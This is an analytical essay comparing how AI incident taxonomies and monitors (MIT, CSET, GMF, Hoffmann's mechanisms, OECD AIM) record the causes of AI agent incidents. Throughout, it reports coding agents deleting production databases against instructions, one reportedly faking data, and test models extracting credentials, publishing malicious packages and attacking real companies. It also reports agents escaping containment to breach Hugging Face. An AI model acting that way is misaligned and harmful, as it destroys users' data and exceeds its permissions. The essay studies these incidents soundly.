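The Replit and PocketOS incidents match in every MIT field. Entity is AI, Intent is Unintentional and Timing is Post-deployment. Both are in domain 7 (AI system safety, failures and limitations) and subdomain 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness).

Subdomain 7.3 covers AI systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. Both agents did. But the definition would fit almost any AI failure, and four other subdomains also describe parts of what happened:

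- **2.2, AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks:** weaknesses in AI systems, software development toolchains or hardware that lead to unauthorised access, data breaches or unsafe behaviour.
- **5.1, overreliance and unsafe use:** users' misplaced trust in AI systems, including harm from inappropriate use in critical situations.
- **5.2, loss of human agency and autonomy:** people handing over key decisions, or AI decisions that reduce human control.
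- **7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values:** systems that act against human goals, especially those of their designers or users.

The next table tests each one against the facts of the two cases.

| Subdomain | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Weak fit: the shared database was unsafe, but the agent needed no extra access to reach it | Good fit: the exposed token gave the agent access that its task did not require |
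| 5.1 | Partial fit: Lemkin relied on written instructions, but had little else to rely on | Partial fit: an agent worked unsupervised within reach of a production token |
| 5.2 | Weak fit: the agent overrode a human decision, but the definition mostly concerns lasting loss of control | Weak fit, for the same reason |
| 7.1 | Good fit if the freeze was in force as Lemkin describes | Partial fit: the deletion went against the user's goals, but may have been a mistake about which system it affected |

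For Replit, 7.1 fits at least as well as 7.3, since the agent reportedly acted against an explicit instruction. For PocketOS, 2.2 is the strongest alternative. It would direct attention to the token, which a company could act on the same day.

Slattery and colleagues wrote that some risks span several of their domains. Each AIID record shows one domain and one subdomain, so the database does not capture the overlap that the original taxonomy allowed.

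Subdomain 7.3 seems to be used as a default, since it holds 253 of the 261 incidents in domain 7. A researcher who searched under 7.1 in the AIID for agents that acted against their users' goals would find at most eight incidents, which would not include either of these two deletions.

### How the classifier works

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the software that first produced the MIT codes. For each incident, it sent two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. In the first, the model read all the raw reports, wrote a summary, identified the harms and assigned the causal fields, domain and subdomain. In the second, it rated the severity of each type of harm on a numerical scale.

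The model rated severity in a second request, which contained only structured information about the harms. Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong classifications, so this request left it out. But the model chose the main cause in the first request, which included the commentary. Leaving it out is at least as important for the cause field, because commentators are more likely to argue over who was to blame than over how much data was lost.

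The choice of reports matters for the same reason. A classifier can't weigh evidence that isn't attached to the record. The three reports attached to the PocketOS record come from Tom's Hardware, PC Gamer and Cybersecurity News, and Railway's own account isn't included.

The software also wrote a short justification for each decision and a confidence rating for each incident. These would help readers spot doubtful labels, but the AIID's record pages show only the labels, under the heading "Machine-Classified". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's own tracker also lists the possible causes that the model identified for each incident. The pipeline can therefore already produce several causes for one incident, but the AIID displays only the main one.

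Paeth and colleagues point out that sometimes nobody can know whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. Companies may lack the relevant logs or may have lost them. So they recommend methods that allow for uncertainty, such as the GMF taxonomy's practice of marking a label as known or only potential. The Entity field has no such mark, so an admitted cause and a guess look the same in it.

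### How well it agrees with people

Mylius spot-checked the early results and estimated that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. That figure covers only severity, and the best evidence on the causal fields comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's June 2026 pilot study.

Eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time, classified ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same incidents, using only the raw reports and the same instructions as the models. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on one answer for each rating.

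| What was classified | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Weighted kappa | 0.31 between the two humans; several models did better |
| Risk level under the EU's AI Act | Weighted kappa | 0.56 between the two humans; four of eight models scored below zero |
| Entity, Intent and Timing together | Exact match | Every model comfortably exceeded the human baseline |
| Domain | Exact match | Most models were close to the human baseline |
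| Subdomain | Exact match | Some models fell short by about one incident in ten |

Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, and a score below zero means less agreement than expected by chance. The human baseline is how often the two reviewers agreed before their discussion.

The encouraging result for the causal fields isn't evidence that coders can identify the main cause of an agent incident. The study pooled 30 ratings, three for each incident (Entity, Intent and Timing). Ten of those were for Timing, which is easy to get right because it is nearly always Post-deployment.

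The AIID's own counts give a rough idea of how often coders would agree by chance. If two coders assigned values at random, in the proportions found across the 988 incidents, their chance of matching on a field would be the sum of the squared shares. For Entity this is 0.707² + 0.284² + 0.008², or about 0.58. The same sum gives about 0.50 for Intent and 0.94 for Timing, so on average the coders would match on 67 per cent of the pooled ratings. The pilot's ten incidents had a different mix of values, so the exact figure would differ, but a raw match rate makes the causal fields look more reliable than they are. A kappa for Entity alone would be more useful.

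The sample also included few incidents like those at Replit and PocketOS. The researchers chose one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common, so only two of the ten came from domain 7. For the fields with one rating per incident, one changed answer moves the score by ten percentage points. The MIT AI Risk Initiative treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

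Agreement between reviewers is also a limited measure when a harm has several causes, because reviewers who choose different labels can both be right. The reviewers discussed any such disagreement and settled on one label, and the study scored the models against that label. A model could therefore score very well by learning which of two valid causes the reviewers preferred.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. It also acknowledges on the tracker's front page that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation. Both statements are fair for a ten-incident pilot, and on both pages the Initiative advises readers to check any trend through further analysis.

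The labels may soon change because the MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify every incident with an updated model and revised instructions. The share of incidents attributed to AI could then shift because of the new model or instructions, even if the incidents are the same. In the pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, giving the same answer in repeated runs 94 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

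### Anthropic's tests, which have no codes

In November 2026, the AI Incident Database's records of the Anthropic tests had filled-in role fields but no MIT codes. These records are *Incident 1627* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.7, *Incident 1628* (2026), on Claude Mythos 5, and *Incident 1629* (2026), on the internal research model. The record of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face has no MIT codes either. The MIT tracker covers more incidents than the AIID's taxonomy page did in July and may have codes for these. But the AIID's own cause counts leave out some of the most important agent incidents of 2026.

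These incidents would be hard to code. Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a combination of misconfigured infrastructure, incorrect information given to the models and insufficient monitoring, all of which are human contributions. The AIID's descriptions mention none of these and concentrate on what the models did. Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a production database, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and the research model scanned about 9,000 internet targets. A coder would choose AI as the main cause from the descriptions alone, but Human from Anthropic's July explanation alone.

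The intent field would be no easier to fill in. The models were trying to break into a target, so a successful break-in was an expected result of their goal. Anthropic expected them to attack a fictional company, so it did not expect the harm. In the case of Opus 4.7, a real company's web domain matched the fictional target's, and the model continued to attack after recognising that the company was probably real, so either value for intent would leave out part of what happened.

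Several subdomains would fit too. The models' conduct could belong in 7.1, for acting against human goals, or in 7.2, for dangerous capabilities, which include hacking. The open connection might place the incident in 2.2. Subdomain 4.2, on cyberattacks, fits the harm well but belongs to the domain for malicious actors, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular set out to attack a real company.

The research model is hard to code for timing, a field on which coders would normally agree. Only Anthropic and its contractor were using the model, so under the taxonomy's definition the risk arose before deployment. But the AIID names Anthropic and Irregular as its deployers because they operated it. The model also broke into a real company's application.

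## Human-coded taxonomies that allow several causes

Before language models took over most of the classification, people coded AI incidents by hand, and several of their schemes allowed more than one cause per incident. The first taxonomy in the AI Incident Database came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. McGregor (2021) introduced it in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, arguing that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently, so the database should host several taxonomies instead of one official view.

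The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the counts for that scheme's 100 incidents. Coders could choose more than one "causative factor" per incident. They assigned specification, meaning that the system's behaviour didn't match what its designer or operator wanted, to 45 incidents. They assigned robustness, meaning that the system became unsafe because of its surroundings or inputs, to 35, and assurance, meaning that nobody could adequately monitor or control the system, to 16. The cause is unknown in 22. These add up to 118, so some incidents have more than one cause. A coder could apply all three factors to PocketOS, but they all describe failures within the AI system, so none covers the token that the company left where the agent could find it.

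The coders could give only one value for intent. They chose accident for 72 incidents, unclear for 24, and deliberate or expected for 4. The MIT classifier's nearest value to unclear is Other, which covers only 1.2 per cent of incidents, about a twentieth of the coders' rate. The incidents and definitions differ, but better press reporting of intent surely does not explain a gap that large.

### The CSET AI Harm Framework

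CSET revised its scheme in 2023. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) count an event as AI harm only if an identifiable person or thing suffered harm, or could well have, and the harm is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The coder must trace a clear chain of events from that behaviour to the harm, and the harm must be one that would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. An event doesn't qualify merely because the AI was part of a larger system that caused harm.

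This is a but-for test for the AI, and coders record the result in a separate field as yes, no or maybe. The definition on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page is slightly weaker, because coders can answer yes if the harm *may* not have occurred had the technology acted differently. The PocketOS incident is a yes under either wording. For the Amazon outage, "maybe" would be the safest answer, since the account of Kiro's decision comes only from unnamed sources.

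A yes in this field means that the AI was a cause, and it doesn't rule out human causes. But the framework has no matching field for the user, where coders could record whether the harm would have occurred if somebody had set narrower permissions or required approval. The closest is a free-text field for abnormal operating conditions, which coders usually leave blank. For PocketOS, the CSET codes would establish the agent's contribution, but the company's contribution would appear only if a coder mentioned it in the notes.

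The framework does record one part of the user's configuration, which is the amount of human supervision. Its autonomy field has three levels, and the lowest number means the most autonomy. At level 1, the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight. At level 2, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it in real time. At level 3, it only makes suggestions, and a person decides whether to go ahead. The four agent incidents would probably receive these codes:

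| Incident | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | 1 or 2 | Lemkin was directing the agent in conversation, but may not have been watching when it ran the commands |
| PocketOS | 1 | Nobody appears to have been supervising the agent |
| Kiro | 1 | Engineers reportedly let it work without intervening, although it asks for authorisation by default, which would be level 3 |
| Anthropic tests | 1 | The models continued for many steps and nobody stopped them |

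The code for the Replit incident depends on which definition the coder uses. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page requires a person who actively observes the system, while its page of field definitions requires only a person who can observe it. Lemkin might meet only the second condition.

The autonomy field also doesn't record what the agent had permission to do. An unsupervised agent that can only read files gets the same code as one with a token that can delete a company's data. For agents, permissions may matter more than supervision, since a supervisor has little chance of stopping a deletion that takes nine seconds.

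CSET's questions about testing suit the Anthropic incidents better than any MIT field. Coders record whether developers were testing a system in controlled conditions, such as on an isolated computer system, or in operational conditions, which resemble real use. Anthropic and Irregular meant to run controlled tests, but the open internet connection exposed real companies. Coders could therefore use these questions to record the effect of the misconfiguration, but not who was responsible for it.

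Two CSET annotators independently classified every incident. Colleagues then reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. They don't give a kappa, so it's hard to judge how much disagreement remained.

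Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET codes in 2024. CSET (2023) reports on its project page, since updated, that it coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has discontinued the work. Coding therefore ended a year before the Replit deletion, and none of the four agent incidents has CSET codes. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, ten of the 13 harm categories in the MIT tracker come from CSET.

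### Known and potential causes in GMF

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers causes in more detail. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for incidents about which outsiders have little technical information (*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, 2023). Coders label what the AI system was for, how it worked and which technical failures led to the harm. They mark each label as "known" if it is almost certainly right, or "potential" if it is probably right. They also attach supporting passages from news reports and explain their reasoning in a comment.

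In the first 41 incidents, coders found an average of 3.78 technical failure causes per incident. Some causes interact. For example, developers may be unable to diagnose or fix a system's bias because they can't see how the model reaches its answers. Just over half of all the labels, including those for goals and methods, were marked only as potential. A single-choice field would have dropped nearly three causes from the average incident and would not have shown how certain the remaining one was.

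Pittaras and McGregor use Incident 72 to show how the method works. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, whose software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The coding has four steps:

1. The coder reads the reports and labels the system's goal as Translation, which the reports state outright.
2. The coder looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. These include gender bias in Google Translate and a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.
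3. One report mentions that Facebook had moved to neural machine translation. With this, the earlier incidents and expert knowledge of translation software, the coder chooses two labels for the method: Neural Network and Distributional Learning.
4. The coder considers the known weaknesses of such systems, including their trouble with languages for which little training data exists. Another report explains that the many dialects of Arabic make mistakes a regular occurrence. The coder chooses two failure causes: Distributional Bias and Limited Training Data.

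Both causes are plausible, and both concern the translation software, but the police also contributed to the harm. They would probably not have arrested the man if an officer who read Arabic had checked the post first. Neither failure label covers the decision to arrest him without that check, because GMF's failure field is for technical causes.

A user's permissions have no natural place in GMF for the same reason. Among the common labels on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the closest is Unsafe Exposure or Access, which is a known cause in 47 incidents, second only to Generalization Failure with 68. A coder could reasonably apply it to PocketOS, since the token gave the agent access to the production database. But this would classify the incident as a technical failure of the AI system, without showing that the company had left the token where the agent could use it or that Railway's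 design had encouraged broad access. The coder could explain both points in the comment, but they wouldn't appear in any count.

The distinction between known and potential causes would still be useful for agent incidents. At PocketOS, the exposed token would be a known cause because Crane admits it. The agent's supposed guess about the staging environment could be at most a potential cause.

Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the AIID includes harms with no technical failure, such as those from malicious deepfakes, and say that coders needn't apply GMF to them. That is sensible for a deepfake, where the software did what its user wanted. It works less well for PocketOS, which has both technical and human causes. GMF would record several of the technical causes, and a reader could easily mistake that list for a complete one.

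Pittaras and McGregor saw this limitation and planned to add the perspectives of experts in AI governance and human factors. The AI Incident Database now describes GMF as covering "technological and process factors", but its failure fields are still only for technical failures.

Hand coding is still practical when a taxonomy allows several causes. GMF had been applied to 188 incidents by 2024, and Pittaras and McGregor estimated that an incident takes three to five minutes to code once the right labels exist. At that rate, one person could code the roughly 1,800 incidents now in the database in 90 to 150 hours, though new kinds of incident would need new labels and take longer. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two people independently assigned one or more failure categories to each of the 874 incidents then in the database, and resolved their disagreements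 after every hundred.

### Six mechanisms of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025) classifies human causes of harm alongside technical ones. CSET's earlier coding had shown that human mistakes, AI errors and deliberate abuse all affect the chain of harm, the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. Hoffmann sorts these influences into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional. The table applies them to PocketOS.

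| Mechanism | What it covers | Fit with PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | A developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude images | None |
| AI misuse (intentional) | A user does harm with a system against its developer's intentions | None, because nobody meant to do harm |
| Attacks on AI systems (intentional) | A cyberattack changes what an AI system does | None, because there was no attacker |
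| AI failures (unintentional) | A system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output | Good: the agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete |
| Failures of human oversight (unintentional) | A person and an AI system work together, and the person fails to catch a problem | Partial: nobody was in a position to stop the deletion |
| Integration harm (unintentional) | A system causes harm because of the setting in which somebody deploys it | Partial: the agent could reach a production token, and Railway carried out deletions at once |

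Human oversight fits the PocketOS case only partly, because Hoffmann's examples involve somebody whose job was to check or supervise, and nobody at PocketOS had a comparable job. In one example, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to detect cheating in an English test that immigrants took for British visas. The software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS could declare a result invalid, and they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests.

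Partly self-driving cars are a closer comparison. US investigators found many crashes in which the car returned control to its driver less than a second before impact. Hoffmann discusses such accidents under failures of human oversight, but also gives driver-assistance accidents as examples of AI failure. These harms are jointly caused, and the scheme can record both causes.

Integration harm is the most natural category for recording a user's permissions. Hoffmann's short definition, harm that follows unintentionally from deployment in a given context, lets a coder also choose AI failure. But the longer explanation adds that the system works as intended and that the trigger isn't a malfunction. A coder who has already chosen AI failure for PocketOS therefore has a reason to reject integration harm and leave out the token, even though the scheme allows several mechanisms.

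Hoffmann tested the six mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents from the AIID, and could count an incident under more than one. AI failures were the most common, with 89 incidents (44.5 per cent). Hoffmann couldn't tell whether another 48 were harm by design or misuse, because outsiders usually can't identify the model behind a system. Most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. The totals don't show how often two mechanisms occurred together, so some of the 89 may also have involved poor oversight or an unsuitable setting.

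The 44.5 per cent is well below the 70.7 per cent of incidents that the MIT classifier labels as mainly caused by AI. The samples differ, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that the MIT label also covers many deepfakes and scams.

Hoffmann accepts that the categories are simplifications. Attackers often target AI systems to misuse them, and poor performance and poor oversight can occur together. Intent is also a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm between accident and malice. In borderline cases, Hoffmann assumes that the harm was unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. This rule raises the number of harms classed as unintentional, and it would include the Amazon outage even if, as one employee told the Financial Times, it was entirely foreseeable.

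Hoffmann replies that the categories remain useful because they show whom a remedy should address: the developer if they designed the system to do harm, or the user if they misused an ordinary system. This is a good reason to separate harm by design from misuse, but it helps less with PocketOS because, as Hoffmann concedes, unintentional harms are harder to trace to a precise cause and often need action by several parties.

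A coder who recorded all three mechanisms that fit PocketOS would at least direct attention to more than one party, since AI failure concerns Cursor and Anthropic, while oversight and integration concern PocketOS. Railway is harder to place because Hoffmann mainly discusses the developers, deployers and users of AI, and Railway was none of these. The Anthropic tests are also hard to code, because an AI system carried out the attack and the attack mechanism covers attacks on AI systems.

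### Causes and responsible parties in privacy and ethics incidents

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) has more categories for what an organisation sets up or neglects. It covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers coded the reports independently in weekly batches, met to settle disagreements and revised the codes as they went. They could assign each incident several causes and several responsible parties.

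| Type of cause | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational, such as using people's data without informed consent | 117 | 58% |
| Human, such as abuse of AI tools or too much trust in them | 69 | 34% |
| AI technical, such as errors and bias | 25 | 12% |
| No information | 15 | 7% |
| AI developer, such as building in a privacy-invasive function | 10 | 5% |
| Governmental, such as gaps in the law | 8 | 4% |

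The large organisational share partly reflects the sample, because privacy incidents often concern consent and legal compliance. Hadan and colleagues also checked 20 reports that AIAAIC had not labelled as privacy or ethics issues and found that 12 met their definitions, so the sample leaves out many relevant cases. Some of the causes explain a controversy better than a harm. For example, a lack of public trust in AI counts as a human cause, and one case listed under it is that more than 56,000 South Korean parents opposed AI textbooks.

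Other studies find different leading causes. Hoffmann's largest category is AI failure. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analyses 499 incidents and attributes most of them to use-related issues, though they often harm people other than the user. These results may be compatible, because the studies sampled different incidents and gave their coders different lists of causes. For the same reasons, they can't establish whether organisations, users or AI systems cause the most harm.

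Hadan and colleagues can describe a joint cause in some detail. In one incident, a facial recognition system mistook a woman for a banned shoplifter, and the shop made her leave even though she had shown three forms of photo identification. They cite this case under AI error, AI bias and excessive trust in AI. The first two causes are technical and the third is human, so the record includes the part played by both the software and the people in the shop.

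PocketOS would also fit their codes fairly well, although they designed the codes for other kinds of incident. The exposed token could count as a lack of data protection, and the missing safeguards against a wrong deletion as a lack of fail-safe measures, both of which are organisational causes. A coder could add an AI malfunction for the agent's part, and name PocketOS as an organisation that had adopted AI. Railway would again have no obvious place among the responsible parties, which include AI developers, users, adopting organisations and suppliers of large datasets.

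Although the coders could assign several types of cause to an incident, they mostly found only one. If the 15 incidents without information have no other cause, the remaining 187 share 229 labels, or about 1.2 each, so at least 145 of them (78 per cent) have only one type. The true number of causes is higher, because two organisational failings in the same incident count once in the table. The coders also worked from AIAAIC's summaries of public reports, which may leave out some causes.

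## How the OECD monitor labels an event without a cause field

The OECD's monitor, AIM, has no field for what caused an event. Its definition counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. Any one of these three is enough, and the entry doesn't record which it was.

AIM therefore avoids the problem with the AIID's Entity field. The PocketOS deletion qualifies regardless of whether the agent or the company was mainly responsible, so no one has to choose between them. But researchers can't count causes in AIM either, and have to look for them in short texts that a language model wrote for another purpose.

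### From news articles to an entry

Since November 2024 the OECD has built AIM's entries in five steps:

1. AIM retrieves events from Event Registry, the news service. An event here is a cluster of articles about the same happening, tagged with a concept such as machine learning or facial recognition.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to AI incidents and hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
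3. The models repeat this for each article in the cluster, using the article's content instead of the summary. The event then takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other metadata from the top three articles, which must come from different outlets. An article's rank depends on its outlet's rank in its own country.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

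For the last step, the software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Summaries of different events can be very similar, for example when two coding agents delete two companies' databases, so it makes sense to have a language model make the final decision.

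The majority rule in the third step can turn an incident into a hazard. In the OECD's example, the models first class an event as an incident, but two of the three articles about it seem to describe a hazard, so the event becomes a hazard. The rule is a sensible check on misleading summaries, but it counts articles without considering how good their evidence is. If one newspaper reports that an agent destroyed a company's data and two others publish commentary on what agents might do next, the rule would class the event as a hazard even though the harm occurred.

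The labels can also differ between entries on the same event. In October 2026 AI systems found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, and some sites went offline while their owners installed fixes. The OECD has two entries on the event, dated a day apart. It labels one an incident because of the outages and the other a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred, although the second entry's summary also mentions outages.

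In May 2026, the OECD listed a Brazilian system as an AI incident even though it had reduced motorcycle accidents. The model's explanation was that preventing harm fitted the definition. By the autumn, AIM's explanations referred to a "Beneficial Use" category, which would suit the Brazilian system. That category isn't among the three on the methodology page, so the software may have changed since the OECD wrote the page. The page gives no error rate and describes no human review at any step.

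### Causes that emerge after four days

AIM stops adding articles to an event after four days, a period the OECD chose to capture the peak of media coverage. It also writes an entry's summary and metadata only once, when it adds the entry.

Companies often need longer than four days to work out what went wrong. Anthropic revised its explanation of the security tests 41 days after it first disclosed them. Articles about the revision would have come too late to join an entry from July. Even if the software had matched them to that entry by their summaries, the July metadata would have stayed the same.

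The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, shows what happens to a story that develops over weeks. AIM has several entries related to it:

- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, attributes the breach to an agent's "malfunction and unauthorized use".
- The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), dated 28 July, adds that the agent also entered a customer's account at Modal Labs.
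- The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated 31 July, is a hazard. Its explanation is that no direct harm has occurred yet, despite the breaches in the title.
- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), dated 6 September, also covers the attack on Hugging Face and refers to "malfunction and misuse".

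Anyone who counted entries would count this breach more than once, and might mistake the hazard for a separate near miss. The account of the cause also changes between entries, and AIM has no way to mark the latest one.

The four-day window starts when the news breaks, so a party that replies to journalists quickly is more likely to get its version into the entry. AIM's entry on the Kiro outage dates from February 2026, when the Financial Times reported the outage. Amazon disputed the report at once, and its claim of user error appears in the OECD's summary but not in the explanation below it.

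### The Replit and PocketOS entries

Every AIM entry has a short machine-written rationale under the heading "Why's our monitor labelling this an incident or hazard?" To justify the label, the rationale only has to show that an AI system was involved and that harm occurred. It may mention causes, but it doesn't have to mention all of them.

The rationale in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse". The next sentence mentions only malfunction, and neither sentence identifies anyone who misused the agent. Jason Lemkin, the user, had no harmful purpose and had told the agent to change nothing. The rationale also describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin had reported that the rollback worked.

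The OECD's rationale for the PocketOS event refers to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the database and backups. The summary adds that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Neither text mentions the production token or the cloud host, Railway.

SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* and Techzine both mention the token's broad permissions, so the omission probably comes from the choice of articles or from the model's summary of them.

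Together the two entries are misleading about the users' part. The word "misuse" appears in the Replit entry, where the user's contribution is hard to establish. The PocketOS entry includes no human cause, although the company's founder admitted a mistake. A researcher who searched AIM's text for "misuse" would find the Replit entry and miss the PocketOS one.

Other AIM entries record joint causes when the model happens to include them. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the production database and backups of a site belonging to Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, during a server migration. The summary cites overreliance and insufficient safeguards. The rationale describes both use and malfunction, and adds that nobody had manually reviewed the commands or validated the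 backups.

The OECD gives less explanation in two similar cases. In *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), a photographer asked Google's coding tool to delete a folder and lost a whole drive. According to the rationale, the user was not a developer and relied on the tool. In *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an agent deleted hundreds of Summer Yue's emails after ignoring a safety rule she had set. The OECD attributes the loss to "malfunction and use" but doesn't explain what, if anything, was wrong with the use.

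A rationale can even describe a different story from the summary above it. The summary of an October 2026 entry describes a former investigator in Georgia who used Flock, a network of cameras that read licence plates, to stalk his ex-wife. The rationale discusses mass surveillance and a mapping tool, and doesn't mention the investigator. The model probably generated it from another article about Flock. Anyone who coded causes from the rationales would miss a clear case of deliberate misuse.

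### What the structured fields contain

The rest of each entry consists of labels that users can compare across events. These are the labels for the two deletions:

| Field | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Harm types | Economic/property; reputational | Economic/property; reputational |
| Affected stakeholders | Business | Business; consumers |
| Industries | IT infrastructure and hosting; digital security | Real estate; IT infrastructure and hosting |
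| Business function | Research and development; ICT management and information security | ICT management and information security |
| AI system task | Content generation; interaction support/chatbots | Content generation; goal-driven organisation |
| AI principles | Accountability; privacy and data governance; robustness and digital security; safety; transparency and explainability | Safety; robustness and digital security |

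All six fields accept several values, so AIM can record that a deletion affected two industries, but it has no field for recording that the deletion had two causes. Some labels are also wrong. The model chose real estate for PocketOS, which serves car rental firms, probably because the articles described a rental platform.

The task field isn't a reliable way to find agents. Of the six entries on Replit, PocketOS, Kiro, Claude Code, Antigravity and OpenClaw, only those on PocketOS and OpenClaw have the label "goal-driven organisation". The label also appears on an entry about Barclays cutting 5,000 jobs.

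Autonomy level would be a better guide. AIM uses four levels, from "no-action autonomy", where the system only supports a person, to "high-action autonomy", where the system acts without human involvement. Among 36 of the newest entries in late October and mid-November 2026, 22 had an autonomy level. The 22 include two agent cases, both rated high. In one, AI agents entered US bank customers' accounts without authorisation. In the other, hackers used a tool called Artex to automate attacks.

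The individual pages for Replit, PocketOS and Kiro show no autonomy level, but this doesn't prove that the value is missing. The OECD's *Automakers Advance 'Eyes-Off' AI Driving Amid Safety and Liability Concerns* (2026) is entirely about autonomy and shows no level either, so AIM may leave the field off its individual pages.

The levels aren't consistent where they appear. In October, AIM rated smart glasses used to cheat in a South Korean exam as low-action. In November, the OECD rated two more entries about cheating with smart glasses in South Korea as high-action. The low rating makes more sense, because in each case a person wears the glasses and writes down the answers. The Brazilian system for motorcyclists, which mostly sent alerts to riders, also received the highest level.

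### A reporting form that asks about causes

The OECD has also published a form with a mandatory question about cause. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a common list of questions for governments and other bodies that collect incident reports. They started with 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the AIID, AIM, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that supplied important missing details, for a total of 29.

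Seven of the framework's 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. AIM's entries contain some version of five of these. They have no submitter because they come from the news. The system's relation to the incident is therefore the only mandatory criterion that AIM could code but doesn't, even though Perset and colleagues wanted AIM to label media reports with the framework's criteria.

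Annex B of the framework specifies how submitters answer each question. When asked how the AI system relates to the incident, they can tick several checkboxes and add text. One checkbox is for unintended or wrongful use, so a submitter can report misuse along with another cause. Others link the incident to the training data, the AI model or the interaction of several AI systems.

Only two criteria are single-choice, namely how widely the system was deployed and its maximum autonomy level. Kiro asks for authorisation by default but reportedly worked without intervention before the outage, so its maximum level would be high. But this answer describes what the product can do, and a reader would still not know how the engineers had set it up that day.

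### Annex C applied to PocketOS

Annex C defines six possible links between an AI system and an incident. Perset and colleagues class the first three as direct and the last three as indirect. They ask submitters to select all the links that apply and describe any that are not listed. The table applies the six links to PocketOS.

| Link | Definition in brief | Fit with PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The AI system is the primary reason, through a malfunction or erroneous output | Good: the agent sent a delete request that nobody had asked for |
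| Contributing factor | The AI system played a supportive or secondary role | Possible, if the submitter thinks the token or Railway's design mattered more |
| Failure to act | The AI system missed a problem it should have handled | Uncertain: the founder says Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands, but Cursor's account is missing |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | A user depends too much on the system, or uses it to do harm | Partial: nobody was supervising the agent, but nobody meant to do harm |
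| Human error | A developer, operator or user makes a mistake | Good: operator error includes incorrect configuration, which covers the exposed token |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system works as intended but breaks the law | None on the known facts |
| Other | Anything the submitter adds | Good: Railway deleted the data at once and made the token choices unclear |

A careful submitter would probably select "direct cause", "human error" and "other". That record would include the agent, the company and Railway. Railway had no obvious place in the AIID's role fields or in the schemes of Hoffmann and of Hadan and colleagues. Its part would appear here only as free text, so it wouldn't show up in a chart unless somebody coded the text later.

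Submitters still have to rank causes in one part of the form, where they choose between a direct cause, which is the "primary reason" for the incident, and a contributing factor, which is secondary. To choose, they have to weigh the AI system against everything else, as they do for the Entity field. This causes fewer problems here because they can still select human error.

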